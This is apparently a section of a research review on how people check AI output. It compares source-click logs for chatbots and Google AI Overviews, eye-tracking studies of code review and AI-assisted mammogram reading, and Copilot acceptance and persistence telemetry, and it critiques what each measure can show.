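How much people can read without clicking depends on the design of the page. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, built four versions of a chatbot that all provided the title, web domain and an extract for each source. In one version, these details appeared when the user hovered over a citation, and in another, when the user clicked a button. The other two always showed them, either below the answer or beside it. Reading the same extract therefore leaves a hover in the first version, a click in the second and no trace in the other two. Comparing click rates between chatbots with different layouts could easily give the wrong idea of whose users check more.

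People can also search elsewhere. Kim and colleagues told participants not to, which made their log more complete but removed a check that many people would otherwise use. Villavicencio and colleagues allowed it, and their results suggest that a log can miss many searches. Participants who saw no uncertainty scores reported basing their answer on their own internet search for about half of the questions, but the log recorded searches for only about a third. They may have exaggerated or searched in another tab. Liu and colleagues used a browser extension that recorded when participants left the chatbot's window. This showed when they might be using another tool, but not whether they had left to look up a fact or to read email.

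People can also check an answer without clicking by asking the chatbot a follow-up question. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants could write one, although they knew they would see no reply. They wrote one 67.5% of the time when they disagreed with a wrong answer, compared with 33.4% when they agreed with it. In a sample of 200 questions that the researchers classified, about 18% asked for sources and about 15% expressed doubt or disagreement, as in "Are you sure?" Links partly replaced follow-up questions. When Theta gave the right answer and nothing else, 71.4% of participants wanted to ask something further, and adding links reduced this to 34.4%.

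Real conversations contain many such checks. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify people's replies to chatbot answers in two large public collections. Among 368,644 replies to an answer that contained something to check, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. Only 1.3% of those answers included a web address in the saved record, so most had no recorded link for a source click rate to count. The collections don't record clicks or searches elsewhere. Asking the same chatbot can also fail as a check for the same reason it did for P1014.

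People can sometimes check an answer without outside evidence. Someone who already knows that Brazil has about half of South America's population can reject a wrong answer immediately. Kim and colleagues reduced the influence of prior knowledge by choosing questions that few people could answer, but Ding and colleagues let people ask anything, and some may have asked questions they could already answer. Careful reading can also be enough. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's population at 213 million out of a total of 430 million, yet described this as more than two-thirds. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3% of the time. Those who noticed a contradiction had successfully checked the answer, but click logs would not record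 that check.

The opposite error is to count a click as a check when the person opened the page without reading it or opened it for some other reason. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search answers to a large sample of American adults. People with more trust in the answers clicked more but spent less time on them. The researchers suggest that these people may have clicked less critically. Ding and colleagues found instead that people had less trust in answers whose citations they had inspected, and interpreted the inspection as a sign of suspicion. The two experiments differ in what counted as an inspection and in who chose the questions, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a click cannot serve as a measure of distrust.

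Developers may even read a click as a sign of satisfaction. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses the use of Asta, a set of AI tools for finding and summarising scientific papers, and treats a click on a link as evidence that a report succeeded. Reports that a language model rated as high quality got more clicks than those it rated as low quality. Researchers often use such tools to find papers to open. A click could mean that the person doubts the summary, wants to read further or has found what they were looking for.

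## Source clicks in everyday search and what people say they do

In experiments, participants answer questions that someone else chose. To learn how often people open sources in ordinary life, researchers need records of searches people made for their own reasons. In 2024, Google began putting "AI Overviews", AI-written summaries with links to web pages, above the ordinary results of many searches, which made Google Search an obvious place to look.

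The main evidence is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which found that in March 2025 people clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a source for 22% to 28% of the answers that had links. The first figure is a share of page visits and the second is a share of answers, so the difference in behaviour is smaller than it looks.

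### How Pew reconstructed a month of searches

Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* followed 900 American adults from a panel run by the research company Ipsos, which recruits members from a random sample of home addresses. Each member had installed an app that recorded the pages they visited on at least one phone, tablet or computer. They had agreed to general tracking, not to a test of how they use AI answers. All had been on the panel since at least November 2023, so by March 2025 many had probably stopped thinking about the app.

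The app recorded the address of each page and the time of the visit, but not what the page displayed. A Google results address contains the search terms but doesn't show whether a summary appeared. Pew therefore had an outside service run all 68,879 searches again between 7 and 17 April, 7 to 47 days after the originals. (A 2026 account of the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, dates the re-run to 10 and 11 April.) The re-run produced a summary for 12,593 searches, or 18%.

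The researchers then looked at the next address each person visited after a results page. If it matched one of the first three links cited in the summary, they counted the visit as a click on the summary.

| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | no summary |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

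In most of the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a site that was not among the results.

The delay before the re-run probably makes the 1% too low. If Google displayed no summary in March but did in April, Pew counted a visit in which the person had no summary link to click. If the summary cited different pages in March, Pew could have counted a click on one of them as a click on an ordinary result or as leaving Google. Pew also missed clicks on any source after the third. But it counted clicks on pages that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as summary clicks, which pushes the 1% up.

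### A live record of the same behaviour

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 American desktop users in January 2026 and gave them a browser extension that recorded each results page as it appeared, along with every click. The extension hid Google's AI summaries from some participants, chosen at random.

Among people who saw Google as usual, 28% of searches with a summary and 50% of searches without one led to at least one click on an unpaid link to an outside site. The nearest figures from Pew are 9% and 15%, about a third as high. Summaries are unlikely to explain the gap between the two sets of figures, because it is about the same size with and without them. The desktop users may have clicked more, but Pew's method also lowers the rate. Pew counted visits to results pages, and there were 91,121 visits for 68,879 searches. A person who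 opened a result, went back to Google and then closed the browser added a second visit with no click.

In a later article, Agarwal and Sen write that links inside summaries received "about 8% of all clicks". That works out to about 3 clicks per 100 summaries if "all clicks" means clicks on pages with a summary, or about 10 if it means clicks from all searches. Both figures are well above Pew's 1% and well below the rates in the trivia experiment.

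PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Google dismissed the Pew study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The live record gives some support to the complaint about method, since it suggests that Pew undercounted clicks. It also confirms Pew's main finding that people click less when a summary appears, using random assignment, which Pew did not have.

### A usability study and a survey

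A much smaller study produced higher numbers. Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews* describes 69 paid participants who each did eight set searches in March and April 2025. Six of the searches brought up a summary. Two search-marketing companies sponsored the work. Participants knew the researchers were recording their screens and voices, and they had to talk through what they were doing and state a final answer. On phones, 19% "of participants" clicked a link or link icon inside a summary. On desktops, people did so 7.4% "of the time".

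The second phrase is probably also a share of people, though it sounds like a share of summaries. Eight of the 42 phone users would be 19.0%, and two of the 27 desktop users would be 7.4%. If so, the difference between phones and desktops depends on ten people.

The third figure comes from a survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), in which YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Just over half said they had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week. Of those, 33% said they always or often click the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

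| Study | The figure is a share of | What counted | What participants knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits to a results page with a summary | The next page visited was one of the first three cited | An app was tracking their browsing | 1% |
| Growth Memo | Probably people, over six summaries each | Clicking a link or link icon in a summary | Researchers were recording them during set tasks | 7.4% on desktop, 19% on phones |
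| Reuters Institute | People who recalled seeing an AI answer that week | Saying they click "always" or "often" | They were answering questions about AI | 33% |

### How much of the difference is definition

The share of people who click a source at least once is nearly always higher than the share of summaries that get a click, because someone who clicks only once in six tries still counts as a person who clicks. In the trivia experiment, participants opened a source for 26% of the answers with links, but 39% of participants opened one at least once.

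The same conversion can be applied to the usability study, whose 69 participants had about 414 chances to click inside a summary (69 × 6). The click rate was between 2.4% of summaries, if the ten people who clicked did so once each, and 14%, if they clicked in every summary they saw. The lower figure is close to the 3 clicks per 100 summaries in the everyday logs, so the study gives no firm evidence that its participants behaved differently from people at home.

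The survey is harder to reconcile with the logs. A third of people could always click while the rate per visit stays at 1%, but only if those people use search very little. For example, if one person sees two summaries in a month and opens a source both times, while two others see 99 each and open none, one person in three always clicks but only 2 of the 200 visits include a click. If the people who click see as many summaries as everyone else, and "often" means at least half the time, they alone would produce a rate of about 17% or more. Even if "often" means one time in ten, the rate would be above 3% before counting anyone who clicks "sometimes".

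Reuters Institute describes its results as "broadly in line" with web-tracking data, citing Pew. Both show that most people don't click regularly, but the survey answers probably overstate how often people click. Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember or want to give a respectable answer. Some may also have been thinking of the ordinary results below the summary. People also can't reliably describe how they treat summaries they don't notice, and 19% of the full sample did not know whether they had seen an AI answer. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* found that 13% of adults were unsure how often they come across the summaries.

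The share of people who click through to sources can change greatly with the denominator, even when the survey answers are the same. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of all respondents in 27 countries and territories always or often click from a chatbot to the original news source, but only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, instead reported the figure among chatbot users, which was 42%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the 4% figure and claimed in its heading that almost nobody clicks through.

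### Why experiments produce more clicks

Even the highest everyday estimate, about 10 clicks per 100 summaries, is less than half the rate in the trivia experiment. Part of the remaining gap comes from what each study counted. Kim and colleagues counted a source opened at any point before the participant answered, while Pew counted a source only if it was the next page the person visited.

The situations also differ in ways that would change people's behaviour. The trivia questions were deliberately hard, and the links were the participants' main way to check. Someone using Google can check a summary by opening an ordinary result or searching again, and neither counts as a click inside the summary. Growth Memo reports that participants in the usability study opened a second result "to be sure" in 38% of sessions with a summary, although elsewhere it says that 18% of users opened another page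 to double-check. People may also check more when they know someone is watching.

A fair comparison would count any page that could have served as a check. This raises the rate in Pew's data from 1% to at most 9% of visits, and the rate in the live record to 28% of searches, which is as high as the rate in the trivia experiment. But many of the people counted this way were probably not checking the summary. They may have scrolled past it to a site they already had in mind.

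### When not clicking is a failure to check

A person who doesn't open the sources has failed to check only if they used the summary and a mistake would have mattered enough to justify the effort of opening a page. Someone deciding whether two medicines are safe together should open a source, while someone looking up an actor's age can reasonably stop at the summary. Browsing logs don't record whether a person used the summary or how much a mistake would have mattered to them.

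In a February 2026 survey, 30% of American adults said they don't read AI summaries (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026). When one of them visits a page with a summary and clicks nothing in it, the visit lowers the click rate, even though that person didn't rely on the summary and had nothing to check.

A click that a summary prevents is not necessarily a lost check. When Agarwal and Sen hid the summaries, the share of affected searches that led to an outside site rose from 28% to 46%. These people never saw a summary, so they made the extra visits to get an answer, not to check one. Participants were equally satisfied with Google either way, and over 95% noticed no change or were unsure. This suggests that the summaries often met the need that would otherwise have sent people to a website, though people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

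Some evidence suggests that people take more care when more is at stake. Respondents told the Reuters Institute that they confirm AI answers elsewhere, especially on health and politics. Participants in the usability study scrolled through an average of 52% of the summary for a health question and 34% for a promotional code. Those figures need caution because the report also gives an overall average of 75%, which is higher than the average for any type of question it lists. Pew published a single click rate for all subjects, which doesn't show whether the few clicks were on questions where more was at stake.

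The surveys are further evidence that people don't always click a source because they doubt the answer. In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trust AI search answers said they always or often click through, compared with 20% of those who distrust them. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may use the links to learn more, or may come to trust the answers because the sources support them. In the 2026 survey, 51% of people who click from a chatbot to a news source said they did so to get more detail, which was the most common reason. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news.

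The largest gap in the data on everyday search is the accuracy of the summaries. Pew collected their text but did not assess whether it was accurate, so nobody can use its results to calculate how often people detect errors.

An audit gives a rough idea of what more checking might have found. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. Searches produced a summary 13.7% of the time, so summaries averaged about 13 claims each, and there was about one contradicted claim for every two summaries. A reader who opened the right source could therefore have found a conflict fairly often.

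The audit cannot fill the gap in Pew's data. It covers different searches from a year later, and it tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A summary can accurately repeat a page that is wrong, and a reader who clicked through would find that the page supports the error.

Researchers have begun to combine logs with users' own judgements. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) used a browser plugin to record what people did on a search page, then a pop-up to ask them to rate the AI summary from one to five and give reasons. These answers can help distinguish users who left satisfied from those who gave up, which a log of clicks alone cannot do. To identify failures to check, researchers would also have to save each summary as the user saw it, establish whether it was right, and ask what the user meant to do with the answer.

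## Eye tracking and dwell time in code review and mammogram reading

Browsing logs show which pages a person opened, but not which parts the person read. An eye tracker records where on the screen someone is looking, 60 or more times a second. Researchers have used eye trackers to study how programmers review code that they believe an AI wrote, and how radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with AI support.

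### From gaze to scrutiny

An eye tracker shines infrared light at a person's eyes, and a camera captures the reflections. Software uses these reflections to calculate where on the screen the person is looking, according to *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the radiology society RSNA.

Eyes move over a page in stops, called fixations, and jumps between them, called saccades. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) counts a stop as a fixation if it lasts more than 200 milliseconds. Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as one function in a program, and add up the fixation times in each. If a reviewer's eyes stop on a function three times, for 250, 400 and 300 milliseconds, the total fixation time for that function is 0.95 seconds.

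Using total dwell time to measure scrutiny requires several assumptions. The tracker must be accurate enough to show which line the person is reading. From 70 centimetres away, an error of 1.5 degrees is nearly 2 centimetres on the screen, which can cover several lines of code. The person must also be attending to where they are looking. *What do experts look at and what do experts find* (Wolfe, Wu and colleagues, 2021) observes that people usually do this, but that they can also stare at a page while attending to a finger they are wiggling off to one side.

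Researchers must also decide how large an area around each fixation to count as examined. Wolfe and colleagues tracked 17 radiologists as they searched 80 mammograms for masses, without AI. Even when a reader's eyes were within 2 degrees of a mass, they moved to it within the next three saccades only about a third of the time. Counting everything in a large circle around each fixation as examined will therefore overstate what the reader examined.

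The last assumption is that people take in what they fixate on. In the same experiment, readers had never fixated on about 25% of the masses they missed. They had fixated on another 25% for less than half a second, and on the remaining 50% for longer. Wolfe and colleagues follow a convention that calls a miss after a long look a "decision error", meaning that the reader saw the mass and misjudged it. The time alone doesn't prove this, because a reader can look at something for a full second without registering it. The operators in Berlin similarly opened the right readings without taking them in.

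### Code falsely labelled as AI-generated

Khojah and colleagues tested whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations, with seven years' experience on average, to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, which came from open-source projects and was older than the AI tools ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

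The researchers chose seven code segments, from 2 to 25 lines long, as areas of interest. In two of the four files each participant saw, highlighted comments attributed these segments to a fictional chatbot, CodeForgeAI, and quoted the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each segment had these comments for some participants but not for others, so the researchers could compare reviews of identical code.

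Participants fixated on labelled code for longer, and the difference was larger for more complex code. On a six-line segment with nested conditions, the label added about 5 seconds (33%) to an average of 15. On a 25-line segment, it added about 15 seconds (60%). On the simplest segments, it made little difference. These single-segment estimates are uncertain because participants differed so much from one another.

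Saccade length did not change, averaging roughly 85 to 110 pixels with or without the label. Khojah and colleagues use it as a proxy for thoroughness, because people's eyes make shorter jumps when they read line by line than when they skim. They conclude that the label made people spend more time on the code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

Saccade length is a weak basis for that conclusion. If a reviewer reads a function line by line twice in the same way, their total fixation time doubles but their average saccade length stays the same, even though most people would call the second reading extra scrutiny. Short saccades can also mean the material is difficult, as Khojah and colleagues acknowledge. Their result suggests the label didn't turn skimming into close reading, but participants may have reread the code, worked through its logic or stared at it for longer.

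The extra time may also have come from the prompt in the label, not from caution about AI. Of the fourteen participants who said they had used the prompt in their review, five treated it as a requirement that the code had to meet, seven treated it as documentation, and two did both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, a form of checking that the unlabelled version did not allow. Those who treated it as documentation tended to read the prompt first and then the code. Testing a label without a prompt would show how much of the effect came from believing that an AI wrote the code.

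Labels can change gaze even when they have nothing to do with AI. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students to review six small code changes and varied the priority that the bug report gave each one. A high-priority label increased visual effort but did not affect whether participants accepted the change, and participants did not report being influenced by it.

### What reviewers said and where they looked

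In interviews after the code review, 20 of the 32 practitioners told Khojah and colleagues that they had applied the same approach and criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. The researchers report that these participants still tended to glance at the labels, and see a gap between the reviewers' intentions and their behaviour.

The interviews and the gaze data conflict less than this suggests. A reviewer can apply the same criteria to two pieces of code and take longer over one of them. The increase in fixation time is also an average over all participants, so the 12 who reported changing their criteria may account for much of the increase.

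Of these 12 people, those who trusted AI more said they looked mainly for poor style and inconsistency, because they expected few logical errors, while those who trusted it less said they concentrated on the logic. The eye-tracking data showed no consistent difference in gaze between people who had changed their criteria and people who had not. Two reviewers can look at the same line for the same time while one checks the variable names and the other checks whether the calculation is right.

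In other cases, gaze data contradicted what people said. A test manager with six years' experience trusted AI-generated code more than human code and reported paying it little attention unless there was time to spare, but the eye tracker recorded this person spending more time on the labelled segments.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files, such as a wrong variable or function call, but only to make the reviews realistic. They told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not count the faults people found. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who looked longer caught more errors. However, participants wrote review comments, so a later analysis could count the faults they mentioned.

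### Knowing that an AI wrote the code

An earlier experiment measured both gaze and the errors people fixed. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code written by Copilot, and 20 minutes to repair each one. The researchers told 14 participants where the code came from. Eleven of the other 14 never realised that an AI had written it.

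| Average | Told that Copilot wrote the code | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Total fixation time per task | 254 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Time reading the instructions | 49 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Times they used Copilot per task | 11.2 | 6.1 |

Participants who knew about the AI may have found more bugs because they looked at the code more carefully. They also used Copilot more, and its suggestions may have helped them repair the code. Tang and colleagues don't report testing whether participants who fixated for longer fixed more bugs. The parts of the projects that participants had to repair also contained no correct AI code for comparison, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate.

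The gaze results are also uncertain because the groups were small. The difference in fixation time was exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference in Copilot use did not reach it. The researchers compared many measures between two groups of 14, so chance could easily have produced a few differences of this strength.

Earlier studies suggested that programmers look less at AI-generated code. For *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) had students program a Minesweeper game with Copilot and with a human partner. In the 15 usable recordings, students fixated on each word or symbol of code an average of 2.10 times with Copilot. With a partner, they averaged 2.38 fixations when typing and 2.33 when the partner typed. Al Madi warns that the difference may reflect complacency. However, students produced more code with Copilot, which left less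 time to look at each part, and people tend to look at code as they type it. The experiment did not measure whether students missed more errors with Copilot.

People may also spend less time on the code because they are checking it in another way. Khojah and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers who believed that a machine had written a code change looked less at the code and more at its tests. Measuring only fixation time on the code would have missed the checking they did through the tests.

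### Mammogram reading with AI support

Radiologists in a 2025 experiment looked at less of the breast when they had AI support, but their diagnoses were more accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read the images with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

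| Average | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Cancers found | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast that fixations covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Fixation time on the area with the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

AUC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. The changes in AUC, coverage and fixation time on the cancer were statistically significant, and the other three were not.

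Gommers and colleagues interpret the change in gaze as a more efficient search. In RSNA's press release, Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured the radiologists and high scores led them to take a second look. *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one radiologist whose coverage of a healthy woman's images fell from 12.3% to 9.2% with AI. The radiologist correctly cleared her both times, but a researcher who equated coverage with checking would have recorded a decline.

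These results do not show that the radiologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes. The AI alone was more accurate than the radiologists using it, according to an editorial by Wolfe quoted in AuntMinnie, so they could have improved by following it more closely, without checking it any better. The averages also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with AI. The AI system was different from the one Gommers and colleagues used. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whose images it wrongly flagged.

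| | Cancers the AI missed | Healthy women the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI (median) | 71% | 21% |
| Correct with AI (median) | 39% | 39% |
| Change in gaze with AI | 0.44 fixations per second, down from 0.47 | 0.54 seconds per fixation, down from 0.56 |

Readers therefore had a detection rate of 39% for both kinds of AI error. This was far worse than they had managed alone for the missed cancers, but better for the false alarms. All of them read the cases without AI first, so familiarity may have contributed to the improvement but is unlikely to explain the drop.

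The readers looked less intensively in both situations, by about 4% to 6%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that reduced search effort left cancers undetected, and that readers gave the false alarms a "quicker, more superficial review." Yet their accuracy fell sharply in one situation and rose in the other, so the gaze measures alone would not have shown which readings were going wrong. (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, not the false alarms.)

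The AI's scores may explain why readers dismissed more false alarms. The system marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a mark often meant only mild suspicion. In one case described by AuntMinnie, the AI placed three marks on a healthy woman's images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. They may have taken a low score next to a worrying patch of tissue as a sign that it was probably harmless.

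AI support does not always narrow a reader's search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, tested an AI that drew boxes around possible lesions. With the boxes, readers found the lesions sooner and looked at them longer, but they also took longer overall and covered more of the lungs. The effect on coverage may depend on the type of image and how the AI displays its findings.

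### Rival explanations of a long dwell time

Researchers have interpreted the same kind of gaze data differently. Al Madi took fewer and shorter fixations as a sign of weak inspection, while Tang and colleagues took longer fixations as a sign of greater mental workload. A long dwell time can reflect care or have other causes, and telling them apart requires more evidence.

| Possible cause of a long dwell time | Evidence that would support it |
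|---|---|
| Care: the person is checking the output | They look back and forth between the output and the evidence, and catch more errors without raising more false alarms |
| Difficulty: the material takes anyone a long time | Other people also slow down on the same material, whether or not they think an AI produced it |
| Confusion: the person cannot make sense of it | They cannot explain the material afterwards, and their decisions are no better than those of people who looked briefly |
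| Distraction: the person's mind is elsewhere | They do not scroll, type or move on, and later remember little of what was on the screen |
| Layout: the position of the material draws the eye | The effect moves or disappears when the researcher rearranges the screen |

Researchers comparing how people check correct and incorrect AI output can't easily rule out the effect of difficulty. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, people interpreting chest X-rays with an AI's recommendations looked at the X-ray for longer when the recommendation was wrong. This is encouraging compared with the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which participants opened sources about as often for right answers as for wrong ones. But an AI may be more likely to fail on difficult X-rays, which people would look at for longer even without its advice.

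Difficulty is less likely to explain another difference in the same experiment. When the recommendation was wrong, people looked at the X-ray for an average of 4.26 seconds if they had no explanation and 5.12 seconds if they had one they could check against the image. People with such an explanation also looked back and forth between the AI's advice and the X-ray more often, which suggests that they spent at least some of the extra time comparing the two.

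Layout also affects where people look in chatbot answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded people reading two answers side by side. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but in the left-hand one they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the lines below it. A researcher who compared dwell time on two claims without switching their positions could mistake this effect of layout for greater interest in one claim.

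Body signals might also distinguish concentration from distraction. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded students' brain activity, heart rate, skin conductance and blinking as they programmed with and without AI. With AI, one measure of brain activity was lower only in the first task, and students blinked more only in the second. The researchers interpret both differences as signs of lower engagement. Heart rate and skin conductance did not distinguish working with AI from working without it. Engagement could also fall because the AI is doing part of the work, so these signals cannot show that someone is checking badly.

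Scoring whether people catch errors is the most direct test of care, but a link between long looks and caught errors doesn't show which led to the other. Khojah and colleagues cite a study of code review in which people who fixated longer on faulty code tended to find more bugs. Looking longer may have helped them find the bugs, or they may have looked longer because they had already noticed something wrong, as the Berlin operators who caught the false diagnosis probably did.

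The order of events can help separate these explanations. If a reviewer reads a passage, compares it with the specification and then flags a fault, the comparison probably led to the discovery. If the reviewer flags the fault straight away and keeps looking at it while writing a comment, most of the dwell time came after the discovery. A researcher can tell these cases apart by matching the gaze record to the time of each comment and counting only the fixations before it.

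## Acceptance, editing and persistence of AI code suggestions

Many more programmers use editors that log their actions than work in front of an eye tracker. GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, records what happens to each suggestion. Such automatically collected records of use are called telemetry. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched telemetry from 2,047 Copilot users with their answers to a productivity survey. The researchers worked at GitHub, and the data come from early 2022, when Copilot was a free preview. The figures are out of date, but GitHub and others still use the main measures.

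### One suggestion from display to revert

When a programmer pauses, Copilot may display a suggestion in grey text at the cursor. The programmer can accept it by pressing tab, or dismiss it by pressing escape or typing something else. If the programmer accepts, the software compares the suggestion with what is in the file 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes later.

| Step | Average count per user over four weeks | Measure |
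|---|---|---|
| The software finds a suitable moment for a suggestion | 13,085 | |
| Copilot shows a suggestion | 1,872 | Shown rate: 14% of suitable moments |
| The user accepts it | 504 | Acceptance rate: 27% of suggestions shown |
| It is unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | Persistence: 65% of suggestions accepted |
| It is unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | Persistence: 48% of suggestions accepted |
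| It is mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 | "Fuzzy" persistence: 76% of suggestions accepted |

Persistence is how much of an accepted suggestion remains unchanged after a given time. The fuzzy version allows small edits, measured by edit distance, which is the fewest characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Ziegler and colleagues count a suggestion as mostly unchanged if the edit distance is below 33%, presumably of the suggestion's length.

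Suppose a programmer wants a function that takes a price and a percentage discount and returns the sale price. Copilot suggests this:

```
def sale_price(price, pct):
    return price * pct / 100
```

The code is wrong. For a price of 80 and a discount of 25%, it returns the discount, 20, instead of the sale price, 60. The suggestion is 56 characters long, including spaces and the line break. Three programmers accept it and then do different things.

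| After accepting, the programmer | Edit distance | Share of 56 | Mostly unchanged? | The error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0% | Yes | Remains |
| Replaces `pct` with `(100 - pct)` in the second line | 8 | 14% | Yes | Fixed |
| Renames the inputs `original_price` and `percent_off` | 34 | 61% | No | Remains |

The programmer who found the error and the one who did nothing both count toward fuzzy persistence. The programmer who changed only the names does not, although that programmer's function still gives the wrong price.

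Copilot's measurements stop after ten minutes. The programmer later commits the code, saving it to the project's history, and someone may revert the commit, undoing it. Researchers have to look for those steps in the project's repository, which stores its code and history.

### Acceptance, persistence and reported productivity

The survey asked users how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot." Ziegler and colleagues averaged each person's answers into one score and calculated how strongly each measure from the logs correlated with it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

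| Measure | Correlation with reported productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.24 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions shown | 0.17 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.06 |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes, as a share of suggestions accepted | 0.00 |

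Acceptance rate had the strongest relationship with the scores of any measure, though it accounts for only about 6% of their variation (0.24 squared). Persistence among accepted suggestions had almost no relationship with the scores. The 0.17 in the second row is consistent with this, because it is based on the share of all suggestions shown that remain after ten minutes, and that share is usually higher for users who accept more.

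The result surprised the researchers, who had expected persistence to be the better measure. Their explanation is that a suggestion can be useful as a template even if the programmer rewrites most of it.

None of the 12 statements concerned checking, so the study supports acceptance rate as a rough sign that users feel productive, but not as a sign that they read the code. GitHub advises companies that the rate "reflects relevance and trust", and its documentation suggests that a rising rate means increasing trust and usefulness. But the rate would also rise if programmers stopped reading suggestions before accepting them.

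The acceptance rate can change for reasons unrelated to how carefully people check suggestions or how good the suggestions are. Among American Copilot users in 2022, it was 21.2% during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends, mostly because different people were coding at those times. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that splitting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other could raise the rate.

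GitHub later ran into a similar problem. *The road to better completions* explains that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions." The company now also tries to increase the number of characters that users accept and keep. This is a better measure of how much code Copilot contributes, but as a measure of checking it has the same weakness as persistence.

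### Why people accept code before checking it

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied what programmers do between the events in Copilot's log. They gave 21 people at Microsoft a short programming task. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their session, which software had split wherever Copilot showed a suggestion or the participant accepted or dismissed one. Participants labelled each segment, about 150 per person, as one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or waiting for a suggestion.

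Participants spent an average of 22.4% of session time thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code came second, at 14%. They did some of the verification after accepting the suggestion.

One of the 12 labels was "deferring thought for later", meaning that the participant accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it but planned to check it fully afterwards. Participants used it 61 times. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

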